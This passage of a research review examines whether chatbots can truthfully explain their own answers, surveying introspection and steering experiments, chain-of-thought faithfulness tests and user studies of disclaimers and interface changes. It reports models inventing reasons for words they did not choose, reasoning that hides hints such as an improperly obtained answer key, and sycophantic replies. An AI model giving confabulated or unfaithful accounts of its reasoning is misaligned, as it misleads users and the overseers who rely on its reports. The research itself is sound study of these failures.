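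The question "Why did you say that?" presupposes that the chatbot has access to whatever produced its earlier answer. The chatbot generates its explanation as new text, based mainly on the transcript, most of which the user can also read. It also draws on habits of describing itself that it learned in training. It may have some access to its own internal states, because the calculations it performs on the earlier text can feed into the new reply.

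A model that has only the transcript must infer why it gave an earlier answer, much as a pharmacist might work out why a colleague probably wrote a note. The explanation may be sensible, and even right, but it is an inference rather than testimony. The answer may also have been partly due to chance, though a user who asks for a reason will probably get one anyway.

### Trained self-descriptions

What a chatbot says about its own mind depends heavily on its training, and researchers can change what it says. In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs and values*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) asked three small open-weight models to rate themselves from 0 to 10 on five questions, such as whether they were conscious and whether they had a soul. The average rating was 2.17.

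The researchers then altered the models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They took the average activations for replies that affirmed consciousness and subtracted the average for replies that denied it. The difference gives a direction *v*, which they added to the activations *x* while the model was answering:

*x*′ = *x* + *c* · *v*,

where *c* sets the strength. This technique is called steering, and it raised the average self-rating to 7.04. Disabling part of the models' safety training instead raised it to 4.77.

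The higher self-rating is unsurprising, since Kim, Street and colleagues built *v* from claims of consciousness and chose settings that increased such claims. Other attitudes also changed, which is more interesting. On a scale from −1 (no) to 1 (yes), the models' average answer to whether there is life after death rose from −0.73 to 0.53, close to the human average of 0.61. Their rating for belief in God rose from 4.58 to 5.01 on a six-point scale.

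Steering made the models more like people in only some ways. After steering, they rated the minds of humans at 7.11, chatbots at 6.95 and other technology at 6.82, while a sample of 500 Americans rated chatbots at 2.57 and other technology at 1.86. Because the steered models gave people and machines nearly the same ratings, they may simply have become more likely to say yes to questions about minds.

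A user who asks a chatbot whether it is conscious therefore learns mostly about how its developers trained it, whether it says yes or no. Questions about milder states have a further problem. *Don't Ask* (2026) found that models' numerical ratings of their own states changed when researchers steered those states, but that asking for a rating also disturbed the state, which made the rating unreliable.

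### Can a model observe itself?

Some experiments have found self-knowledge that an outside observer would lack. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict features of their own replies, such as the second letter of the word they would give if asked to continue a list of animals. They also trained a second model on the same records of the first model's behaviour. The second model predicted the first model's replies less accurately than the first model did, which suggests that the first model's self-knowledge did not come only from those records.

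Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o each predicted their own replies more accurately than the other model did. Llama predicted its own replies correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's replies correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own replies correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6% of the time. The researchers also changed GPT-4o's behaviour with further training that contained no questions about the model itself. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour more often than its old behaviour (35.4% versus 21.7%).

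But these abilities were narrow. Before the special training, the models did no better than someone who always guesses the most common answer. Even afterwards, they failed to predict details of longer replies, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. They were also no better than another model at predicting their own sycophancy. Llama correctly predicted whether a hint or a question like "Are you sure?" would change its answer 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o correctly predicted this about Llama 76.5% of the time. When a user asks a chatbot whether it is just being agreeable, this experiment found no sign that the chatbot knows better than another model would.

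Binder and colleagues suspect that the models internally compute the answer they would give and then report a feature of it. If so, a model could predict its answer about a medicine without having information about what led to that answer.

Other tests of self-knowledge have had mixed results. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises one by Song and colleagues, who asked models whether sentences were grammatical. A model's answers matched the probabilities it assigned to those sentences no better than they matched the probabilities other models assigned.

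Experiments on learned preferences come closer to testing whether a model can explain its choices. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, describes a study by Plunkett and colleagues, who trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make decisions using randomly chosen weights for different factors. The models could then report those weights without seeing their own choices. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) also found that accurate reports of learned preferences can emerge without any training on self-report. A model can therefore sometimes report correctly which factors it tends to give weight to, but Singh and colleagues point out that such a report may come from stored knowledge about its tendencies rather than from observing a particular decision.

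### Planted thoughts

Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested more directly whether models can observe their internal states. He recorded the pattern of activations that goes with a word such as "dust", added that pattern while the model was processing a question, and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. To count as a success, it had to report the thought before mentioning the word, so it could not have inferred the thought from its own reply. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one.

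The researchers had told Claude in the question that they might inject thoughts. When they asked only whether Claude was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested awareness of the injected concept. In one failed trial, after they injected "ocean", Claude denied detecting any thought but added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

Singh and colleagues doubt that success on this test shows introspection. In the original design, a model could succeed by noticing that something was unusual without recognising that its internal state had been altered. They therefore added trials with no injection, in which the user's message told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had reproduced Claude's result on the original test, often classified these trials as containing injected thoughts. The models still couldn't distinguish an injected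 thought from the effect of the user's message when the researchers offered both explanations as options.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) partly defends the original finding. It traces how open-weight models detect a planted concept and finds that a general tendency to say yes can't fully explain their success. But detecting the concept and naming it rely on largely separate mechanisms, so a model may correctly report that a concept was planted but name the wrong one. Training also matters. Before its final stages of training, Gemma 3 27B reported a planted concept about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one.

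In a newer experiment, reported in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 3 32B nine sentences, altered its activations on one of them, and asked it which one. The model was right 89.6% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing. But a simple statistical classifier that read the model's activations was right 99.1% of the time, and it scored 37.2% even on an untrained version of the network. The alteration evidently leaves an obvious trace, which a model could report without any wider ability to inspect its own reasoning.

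The alteration was also four times the size of a typical activation, and the model's accuracy fell to 37.7% when the researchers made the alteration at a different layer of the network. It is hard to say what these results imply for an ordinary answer about a medicine, which nobody has tampered with and which presumably has subtler causes.

### An apology for a word the model didn't choose

Judging a chatbot's confession requires knowing independently what happened. Lindsey arranged this in another experiment by asking Claude which word a sentence brought to mind, then replacing its reply with a random word, such as "bread". When he asked whether Claude had meant to say that word, Claude usually answered, correctly, that it had been an accident.

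In other trials, he also added the activation pattern for "bread" while Claude was processing the sentence, before the false reply. Claude Opus 4.1 then apologised less often, more often accepted the word as its own, and invented reasons why the word had come to mind. Adding the pattern after the false reply had no such effect, so the model's account must have depended partly on its earlier internal states and not only on the transcript.

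The experiment supports both sides of the debate. Claude's account drew on real information about its earlier state, but Claude falsely claimed to have chosen the word and made up a reason for the choice. A reader of the conversation could not have told which parts of the account were based on real information and which were invented.

A chatbot's apology may reveal little about why it made a mistake, even though people quote it as testimony. Suppose a chatbot with access to a pharmacy's ordering system cancels the wrong order, then writes that it was careless and ignored its instructions. The system's records can show which order it cancelled, and the instructions can show whether it broke them. But the chatbot may have written "I was careless" only because that was a fitting response to the transcript. It might write much the same if a member of staff had cancelled the order and then blamed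 the chatbot.

### Does reasoning text reveal what influenced an answer?

Some products show users the reasoning a model writes before it answers. This text might seem to be better evidence of why the model gave its answer than an explanation written afterwards. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models on 498 multiple-choice questions to see whether their written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers.

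Each model answered every question once without a hint and again with each of six hints pointing to the same wrong answer. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the answer it suggested. The measure of faithfulness was

faithfulness rate = (influenced answers whose reasoning text acknowledges the hint) / (all influenced answers).

Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. Across 10,276 influenced answers, the rate was 69.7%. It ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models were not consistently better. The type of hint mattered a great deal. (The sixth hint, which only reordered the options, rarely changed an answer.)

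| What the hint told the model | Faithfulness rate |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| A data label lists this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

The lowest rate is directly relevant to whether chatbots hold positions. When a user reminds a chatbot of what it said before, it may give the same answer again, with reasons that never mention the reminder. The user may then mistake this for a conviction the model has newly reached.

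Rates from such tests depend on the method. According to Young, a 2025 Anthropic study with similar hints found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged them 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. In Young's test, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hints 74.8% of the time, perhaps because they were more explicit, the model had changed or the judge was more lenient. Classifying Young's data differently raises the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. The exact figures are therefore not very informative, but in every version of the test, models sometimes failed to acknowledge the hints.

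The final answer mentions the hint much less often than the reasoning text does. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched both for words connected with the hint, such as "professor". Across 10,506 cases where the hint influenced the answer, such words appeared only in the reasoning text in 55.4%, in both places in 32.4%, in neither in 11.8%, and only in the final answer in 0.5%. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, used them in 93% of its reasoning texts and in none of its answers.

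This is a crude measure, because a model can mention a professor without admitting to being influenced, or admit it in different words. The omissions aren't necessarily attempts to hide anything. A final answer is usually a short statement of the conclusion, and nobody had asked the models what influenced them, so Young's experiments don't show how they would have replied to a direct question. But the experiments suggest that a user who sees only the answer will often miss an influence that the reasoning text would have revealed.

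Reasoning text can also mention the right things without the answer depending on them. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested whether individual steps were necessary to the answer in 16 models. In general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of steps were necessary. In OpenAI's o4-mini, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful answers), 74 to 88% were necessary on five of six tasks. Low figures are less concerning on easy questions, where a model may reach the right answer by several routes, but they still mean a user can't assume a listed reason affected the answer.

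### How people read reasoning text

Even where the steps do matter, readers may misjudge how. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether people could tell which sentences in a reasoning text had influenced a later one. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 32B wrote the texts while solving simple school maths problems.

To find the true influences, the researchers deleted one earlier sentence at a time and had the model write the later sentence again. In symbols, let *M*(*q*, *S*) be the next sentence that the model writes, given a question *q* and the preceding sentences *S*. An earlier sentence *s* influences the next one if

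*M*(*q*, *S*) and *M*(*q*, *S* without *s*) differ in meaning.

The researchers turned off random choice, so only deleting a sentence could change the result. Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 questions. Each question listed four earlier sentences, exactly one of which had an influence. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and the best participant scored 48%. Having a scientific background, using AI frequently or taking longer over a question made no difference.

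Agreement among participants was also a poor guide to the right answer. On 25 of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, but it was the right one on only 40% of those questions.

One example shows why the task is so hard. James runs three 60-metre sprints, three times a week, and the model has to work out the weekly total. At one point it writes, "Each sprint is 60 meters." That sentence depended on an earlier one, "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," and not on the one most readers would guess, which restates the problem, including the 60 metres. Deleting the restatement made no difference, presumably because the distance was still in the question.

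The test may be somewhat unfair to readers. They probably looked for the sentence that best justified the later one, whereas Levy and colleagues measured which sentence changed what the model wrote next. A reader could do badly on the test and still follow the argument and spot a mistake in the arithmetic. But someone who wants to know why a chatbot called a medicine safe is asking about causes, and readers in the test identified those little better than chance.

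### What a user can check instead

A chatbot's explanation is more useful as a set of claims about the subject than as a report on the chatbot. If it says that a medicine is safe with alcohol because the two don't affect the same enzyme, the user can look up the enzyme claim. If that claim is false, it gives no reason to believe the answer, whether or not the model used it to produce the answer.

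To find out what influenced an answer, users can copy Young's method and compare answers with and without the suspected influence. A user who wrote "I think one drink is fine" before asking about the medicine could ask the same question in a new conversation without that remark. Binder and colleagues similarly note of their own experiment that one can simply run a model on a situation instead of asking it to predict what it would do.

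One answer with the remark and one without are weak evidence, because answers also vary by chance. If the remark has no effect and the chatbot says "safe" half the time, there is still a 25% chance (0.5 × 0.5) that it says "safe" with the remark and "not safe" without it. If the user asks three times each way, the chance that all six answers follow this pattern is about 1.6% (0.5⁶). A consistent difference over several tries is therefore much better evidence that the remark mattered than anything the chatbot says about it.

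Asking again in a new conversation only helps to test influences that the user can remove. Users can leave out their own opinion and may be able to switch off saved notes from earlier conversations, but they can't delete a company's system prompt or undo a model's training. If either of those leads the chatbot to omit a fact, it may omit the same fact in every new conversation.

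## Do labels, disclaimers and reminders correct mistaken attributions?

Users can't inspect a chatbot's training or system prompt, but the company behind it can tell them about the chatbot, usually in a short notice. Four kinds of notice could each correct a different mistake, as these examples for a pharmacy's chatbot show.

| Notice | Mistake it could correct |
|---|---|
| "You are talking to an AI" | Believing that a pharmacist is writing the replies |
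| "AI can make mistakes" | Assuming that the answer about the medicine must be right |
| "It has no feelings or beliefs" | Thinking that the chatbot worries about the user or is convinced of its answer |
| "The pharmacy does not let it discuss doses" | Taking the company's rule for the chatbot's own judgement, or a partial answer for a complete one |

Learning that a reply comes from an AI need not make people doubt its accuracy. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which people treated a machine's output as more objective and accurate than equivalent output from a person. The user may also expect a computer program to be more consistent than a pharmacist, who can be tired or forgetful. None of the four notices warns that the chatbot may answer differently tomorrow.

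### Telling people that they are talking to an AI

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues had 2,610 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o. As in the earlier experiment by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, hidden instructions made the model treat the participant's actions as justified. Some participants saw no notice, while others saw a banner above the chat throughout that read "This chatbot is AI, not human".

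The banner had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. Participants who saw it trusted the chatbot as much, found it as objective and felt as understood and cared for as those who didn't. They were also just as convinced that they were in the right, and no more willing to make amends. Most of them had probably already realised that they were talking to an AI, so the banner gave them no new information.

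A label may matter more when people don't know that a machine was involved. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), a survey experiment with UK adults, found that people considered online content less accurate when it carried an AI label. Such a label can also make people doubt accurate content, so this effect isn't necessarily an improvement.

Ibrahim and colleagues didn't ask participants whether the chatbot had a mind, but Schimmelpfennig and colleagues did. They told all their participants that GPT-4o was a chatbot, and most still rated it as conscious. Because everyone was told, the study can't show whether the ratings would have been higher without that information.

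### Warning that AI can make mistakes

In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026), 186 medical students judged three cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After they chose one, they read feedback, supposedly from ChatGPT, that argued for the other. Students who also saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for those who saw no warning.

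The title overstates the result. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 2.59, so the warning could have halved the odds of a change or more than doubled them. Students in both groups rarely followed the advice, so there was little reliance for a warning to reduce. Because the researchers deliberately made the cases ambiguous, the trial couldn't test whether the warning helped anyone catch an error.

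In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) gave 400 people two logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and two photographs of jars of beans to count by estimate. Participants answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o, some of it wrong, and answered again. On the logic questions, a disclaimer encouraging people to verify the advice improved appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and one's own judgement when it isn't. The disclaimer did not improve appropriate reliance on the bean estimates.

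This difference may arise because some answers are easier to check than others. Someone who doubts an answer to a logic question can reread the passage and look for the flaw, but someone looking at a photograph of a jar can't count the hidden beans. Answers about a medicine are similarly hard to check unless the user can consult a leaflet or a pharmacist. Each person had only two logic questions, though, so the benefit may not extend to other questions.

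Short warnings that AI makes mistakes may also do little because most people already believe it does. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025, and 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Respondents disliked general warnings and reacted better to advice to check the results. About three quarters of those who answered a question about checking said they checked at least some of the time. This figure is self-reported, however, and most participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment never clicked a link.

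Results for medical disclaimers are also mixed. In *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026), 115 people read 15 invented conversations about problems such as chest pain and heartburn. Disclaimers made them more willing to seek a second opinion in some conversations but not in others. The disclaimers differed in wording, and the researchers did not vary them independently of the chatbot's tone and accuracy, so the study is weak evidence either way.

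### Warnings that describe the fault

Two of Ibrahim and colleagues' banners warned more specifically that the chatbot might agree with participants even when they were wrong, and one added that this had harmed people's relationships and well-being. Both banners made participants trust the chatbot slightly less, see it as slightly less objective and feel slightly less inclined to use it again, with effects of 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations.

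Even so, participants who saw these warnings felt just as understood and cared for, and the warnings did not reliably change how far they thought they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends. The researchers had set 0.15 standard deviations in advance as the smallest effect that would matter. For participants' belief that they were in the right, the confidence intervals include a reduction of up to about 0.2, so the warnings may have had a small benefit that the study could not confirm.

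Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people may accept that a chatbot flatters users but doubt that it is flattering them. They also cite research in which insincere flattery from people still worked after the recipients recognised it. Another, simpler reason may be that knowing a chatbot would agree with you even if you were wrong doesn't tell you whether you are wrong. A participant could discount its support entirely and still hold their original opinion, presumably that they had behaved reasonably.

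Zhou and colleagues used much longer warnings with 500 US adults. One group saw only "AI can make mistakes" below five sample conversations about health. Before seeing the conversations, the other four groups read a series of cards, each describing a risk and giving an example of a bad reply. Two of these groups read about risks specific to health, and two read about more general risks. One group from each pair also read about features of language models that cause the risks, such as generating text by probability.

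People who read the cards rated their trust in chatbots for health information at 2.73 out of 5, compared with 3.13 for those who saw only the short warning. Cards about health lowered trust more than general ones. Explaining the causes made no clear difference. Similarly, Chen and colleagues' machine video did not change how people rated the mental capacities of language models.

The cards did not make people more confident about deciding when to use a chatbot. Average confidence was 3.85 out of 5 with the cards and 3.97 with the short warning, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But people can feel confident and still decide badly, and someone who has just learned about several new risks might reasonably feel less sure. Participants never had to judge whether an answer was right, so the study doesn't show whether the cards helped them catch errors.

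The effect of the cards also depended on what people wanted a chatbot for. After reading them, participants were less inclined to prefer a chatbot to a web search for medical questions or for advice on living with a condition such as arthritis. For emotional companionship, they preferred the chatbot whether or not they had read the cards.

### Telling people that a chatbot has no feelings

Telling people whether machines can have minds can change what they believe. In *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025), participants watched a video arguing either that robots could have a conscious mind or that they could not. Average agreement that robots could have a conscious mind was 6.36 after the first video and 3.02 after the second. The comparison doesn't show how much of this gap came from the video denying robot minds, and the videos were about robots, not chatbots.

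A disclaimer that a chatbot has no feelings can correct little for most users, because people already tend to rate chatbots very low on capacities such as fear and guilt. A disclaimer that it has no beliefs might correct more, but no randomised study seems to have tested this.

A disclaimer may convince someone that a chatbot has no inner life without changing how they respond to it during a conversation. *The Embodied Hijack* predicts that people's responses will depend on how closely a chatbot's conversation resembles a living speaker's, whatever they believe about it. On this theory, a user can sincerely accept the disclaimer and still feel chastened when the chatbot disagrees with them. The prediction needs testing, but *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) describes a similar pattern in teenagers who used companion chatbots. They knew the AI was artificial, but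 some still felt guilt, grief or distress over it.

### Reminders required by law

Some legislators have nonetheless made such notices compulsory. In *Ask the expert* (Higley, 2026), the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo describes a New York law that requires companion chatbot platforms to tell users, at least every three hours, that no human is writing to them and that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion". California passed a similar law, SB 243, in October 2025, but its rules focus more narrowly on minors. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act also requires that people know when they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious.

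These reminders are about what the chatbot is, not how good its answers are. A user in New York could fully accept the reminder and still think that the companion has firm opinions, remembers them and is right about a medicine.

Campos-Castillo and the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius argue that repeated reminders may do harm. People who become attached to chatbots generally already know that they aren't human, so a reminder is unlikely to prevent the attachment and could even strengthen it. Many people confide in a chatbot because they think that, unlike a person, it won't judge them or gossip, and confiding tends to deepen attachment.

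They also worry that someone who has nobody else to talk to may find it painful to hear every few hours that their one companion isn't real. Campos-Castillo adds that this could increase the risk of suicidal thoughts for some vulnerable users.

Each step of this argument is plausible, but it comes from an opinion paper, not a trial of reminders. Ibrahim and colleagues' banner is relevant because it did not make people feel less cared for. However, their participants had one short conversation about a quarrel rather than months with a companion, and a banner that never changes is easier to ignore than a message that interrupts a conversation.

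*The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that people who disclosed more about themselves in companionship conversations with chatbots reported lower well-being. This may be because unhappy people have more to confide. The paper recommends that systems which encourage such disclosure tell users explicitly that the chatbot is not a person, has no feelings and cannot replace human care, but this remedy is untested.

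The two sides disagree less than they seem to. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, Laestadius and Campos-Castillo accept that reminders may be useful in some contexts, and mainly object to requiring them without attention to wording and timing. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* suggests also changing the chatbot so that it lets conversations end naturally and never acts jealous or abandoned when a user leaves. This seems more promising than adding a disclaimer that a companion chatbot can't feel anything while still letting it plead with users to stay.

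### Lessons about AI

A short lesson can teach people which health questions are risky to ask ChatGPT. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically* (Ayre, Taba and colleagues), about 600 Australian adults without a university education saw an animation about asking ChatGPT health questions, a set of images on the same subject, or neither. Their stated intention to use ChatGPT in higher-risk situations averaged 3.1 out of 5 without a lesson, 2.7 after the images and 2.4 after the animation. Their intention to use it in lower-risk situations did not change, so the lessons did not just make people warier of ChatGPT in general. The researchers did not measure what people went on to ask.

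Lessons have been less successful at getting people to reject wrong answers. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned some high school seniors to read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it properly. The students then solved maths puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, half of them wrong. They adopted the wrong suggestions 52.1% of the time, and the text did not significantly reduce this. According to a summary from the University of Warwick, students who had read the text ignored more of the correct suggestions.

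General distrust can make users less accurate, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a chatbot is right 90% of the time, and a user working alone is right 60% of the time. Always following the chatbot gives 90% accuracy. If a lesson makes the user reject one answer in ten at random, accuracy becomes

0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 87%.

The user has become more sceptical and made more mistakes. The lesson helps only if it makes the user reject wrong answers in particular. Peters and Scharlau found a similar problem when people classified images with advice from an AI that became less accurate over time. TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI* reports that urging people to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it.

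Learning better ways to ask questions may help a little. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026), 60 people ranked items by their usefulness for survival, then revised their rankings with GPT-4o. Everyone watched a video about AI that mentioned sycophancy. About half then learned specific ways to avoid it, such as leaving their own assumptions out of the prompt and asking for criticism. The rest learned general tips on writing prompts.

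After the sycophancy training, the chatbot was much less likely to repeat a user's mistaken item at the same place in the ranking. But it still included as many of the users' mistaken items, and the users' final rankings were no more accurate. With only 60 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest improvement.

Higher scores on a test of AI literacy don't show that someone will resist a chatbot's influence. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who did a role-playing exercise about how models learn scored higher on AI literacy than a control group (55.2 versus 51.4), but rated their ability to recognise persuasion by AI about the same (5.53 versus 5.42).

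Longer training doesn't fully protect people from chatbot errors either. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who could consult GPT-4o suggestions with deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those whose suggestions had no errors. The trial didn't compare trained physicians with untrained ones, so the course may still have reduced the effect of the errors.

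*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports the most encouraging result. Among 116 French pupils who worked on a science task with a chatbot, those who had attended a two-hour workshop scored higher and were better at judging the chatbot's answers. A workshop may give pupils practice at evaluating answers, which a short text like Puppart and Aru's doesn't. Finding out whether practice makes the difference would require a trial comparing the two.

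### Showing users a chatbot's rules

Researchers have studied notices about a chatbot's rules the least. AI companies publish some of these rules. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution, for example, both cover how a model should respond when asked for its views on contested subjects. A user who knew such a rule would be less likely to mistake a balanced answer for indecision, or a refusal for a moral objection. But no experiment seems to have shown users these documents, or the instructions in a system prompt, and measured what they concluded.

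*Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest test, though it concerned values. In the study, 149 people in India and the United States each wrote two short texts with an AI that suggested wording. Some first saw a bar chart of the AI's supposed values on subjects such as religion and trust. On average, the AI wrote about 20% less of the final text for those who saw the chart. Their texts were also more distinctive when the chart showed only the AI's values, but not when it compared them with the participant's.

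This shows that a description of a system's leanings can change how people use it, but not that the description has to be accurate. Gao and colleagues produced the chart by asking GPT-4o each of 15 survey questions at least ten times and reporting the average or most common answer. Most of the suggestions participants saw were neutral on the values in the chart, so it may have worked mainly by prompting people to write in their own voice.

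A notice about a chatbot's rules, by contrast, is meant to show users what an answer leaves out. To test whether it does, researchers could instruct a pharmacy's chatbot not to discuss doses, then have people ask it about a medicine that is safe with alcohol only at low doses. Half would see a notice of this rule. The researchers could then record how many people in each group realized that the answer was incomplete, and how many asked a pharmacist afterward.

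Several other combinations of notice and outcome also appear to be untested:

- whether "You are talking to an AI" changes how much of a mind people see in a chatbot they already know is one
- whether "It has no beliefs" affects reliance or helps people catch errors
- whether a warning that answers can change from day to day leads people to ask twice, or to dismiss a contradiction as normal
- whether reminders every three hours, over weeks of use, make lonely people less dependent on a companion or more distressed

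## Do changes to wording and interface help users judge answers better?

A notice such as "AI can make mistakes" is the same whether the answer is right or wrong. Developers can also add "I'm not sure" to an answer, shade doubtful words or show a second answer next to the first. These changes could help users work out which answers to doubt.

Many experiments on wording and interface changes measure whether people trust the chatbot less, but those that record whether people reach the right answer are more informative.

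### Several answers to one question

In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) asked 252 people in the United States and Britain which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Participants gave their own answer, then read one, two or three passages from an AI assistant and answered three questions without looking anything up. Some passages correctly named the United Kingdom and others named Germany, but they otherwise made much the same points in different words.

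People who read conflicting passages rated the AI's capacity about 0.16 standard deviations lower. They also scored about 0.13 standard deviations higher on the three questions, which Lee and colleagues describe as better comprehension. This difference in scores appears only after adjusting for factors such as how many of the passages were right and which came first. Without the adjustment, they scored about the same as everyone else.

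The score also measures more than comprehension. One of the three questions asked for the main answer, and people got it right only if they named the United Kingdom, regardless of the answer in their passages. Conflict helped most on that question (0.24 standard deviations). It helped less on the question about a detail that differed between passages (0.15) and had no significant effect on the question about a detail that was the same in all of them.

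The benefit was clearest with two passages (0.11 standard deviations) and not significant with three. Lee and colleagues suspect that people with three passages to read skimmed them and chose the answer most of them gave. One participant felt confident in the answer "Germany" because two of the three passages had named it.

Lee and colleagues also counted how often people whose first answer differed from the AI's switched to it. When three passages conflicted, they counted the majority answer as the AI's. Adding up their counts gives these totals:

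| Passages | Switched to a right answer | Switched to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| One passage, or several that agreed | 36 of 38 (95%) | 18 of 19 (95%) |
| Three passages, two against one | 27 of 38 (71%) | 11 of 16 (69%) |

Conflict made people less willing to follow the AI, but by about the same amount whether the majority was right or wrong. The contradictions in Chen and colleagues' experiment had a similar effect. However, the numbers here are small, and the two columns describe different people, because only those who started with the right answer could switch to a wrong one.

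Lee and colleagues then resampled their data to imitate assistants that were right between 50% and 98% of the time. People did better with two passages than with one at every level of accuracy, and the advantage grew as accuracy rose. Conflicts between the passages don't easily explain this pattern, because two passages from an assistant that is right 98% of the time would conflict only about 4% of the time. Perhaps people also benefit from reading the same facts twice in different words.

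Showing more than one answer gives users more to read, which may put off those who want a quick answer. Lee and colleagues recommend showing one answer when a model is right more than 90% of the time, because a second could introduce an error, and showing two when the model is less accurate.

In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) had nineteen participants, nearly all graduate students, each consider one question with the help of GPT-4. Participants saw a single answer, ten answers at once, and another ten in which matching colours marked similar sentences. The number of answers had no significant effect on trust, anthropomorphism or how demanding people found the task.

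With 19 participants, the study could have missed even a fairly large effect. Most participants also started with little tendency to anthropomorphise. The interviews are more informative than the ratings because they show how differently people interpreted the same display.

### Why agreement between answers proves little

Several participants took agreement among the ten answers as a sign that the answers were right. One said they wouldn't even check Google if the main answer was always the same. Another thought the model might be drawing on a reliable source.

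Whether this is reasonable depends on why the model makes mistakes. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each run independently has a probability *p* of being right. If *n* runs all agree, then

Pr(the shared answer is right) = *p*ⁿ / (*p*ⁿ + (1 − *p*)ⁿ).

With *p* = 0.8 and three runs, this is 0.512 / 0.520, or about 98%. Agreement would then be strong evidence that the answer is right, as it would be if three pharmacists had each looked up the medicine separately.

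But a model could also be right 80% of the time because it always gets the same fifth of the questions wrong and the rest right. Its repeated answers to each question would then always agree, but the shared answer would be right only 80% of the time. Real models fall somewhere in between, because a mistake learned in training, such as the persistent errors that Tran tested, is likely to appear in most runs.

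The majority can also be wrong, as in one puzzle from Swoopes and colleagues' study. Keira, Clarissa and Olive are unrelated. Keira is the eldest child in her family and has a brother, Clarissa is the youngest in hers and has a brother, and Olive is the youngest in hers and has a sister. The task is to work out who has an elder brother. The answer is Clarissa, but eight of the ten answers reproduced in the paper name Keira first. Several then contradict themselves, for example by stating that Keira's brother must be younger. Participants who counted votes would have chosen Keira, although they could have found the mistake by reading the reasoning.

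Swoopes and colleagues hoped that showing ten different answers to the same question would make the model seem less like a person, because the differences show that it picks words partly at random. This worked for one participant, who thought the answers looked like "word salad". But another found the model very lifelike because its answers varied, and a third pointed out that a person asked the same thing ten times would also vary the details. One participant took the variety as a sign of how much the model knew, whether or not all of the facts were true.

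Some of Lee and colleagues' participants similarly thought the AI had become confused after reading conflicting information. So people can notice a model's inconsistency and still explain it the way they would explain a person's.

### Saying "I'm not sure"

A chatbot can also express doubt in words. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested this with 404 people in the United States. Each person answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source. Most also saw chatbot answers, which were based on real ones from Microsoft's Copilot in 2023 and were wrong on four of the questions.

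One group saw these answers without any expression of doubt. For two other groups, half of the answers began with an expression of doubt, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). A fourth group saw no AI answers, so its agreement rate is how often people reached the AI's answer on their own.

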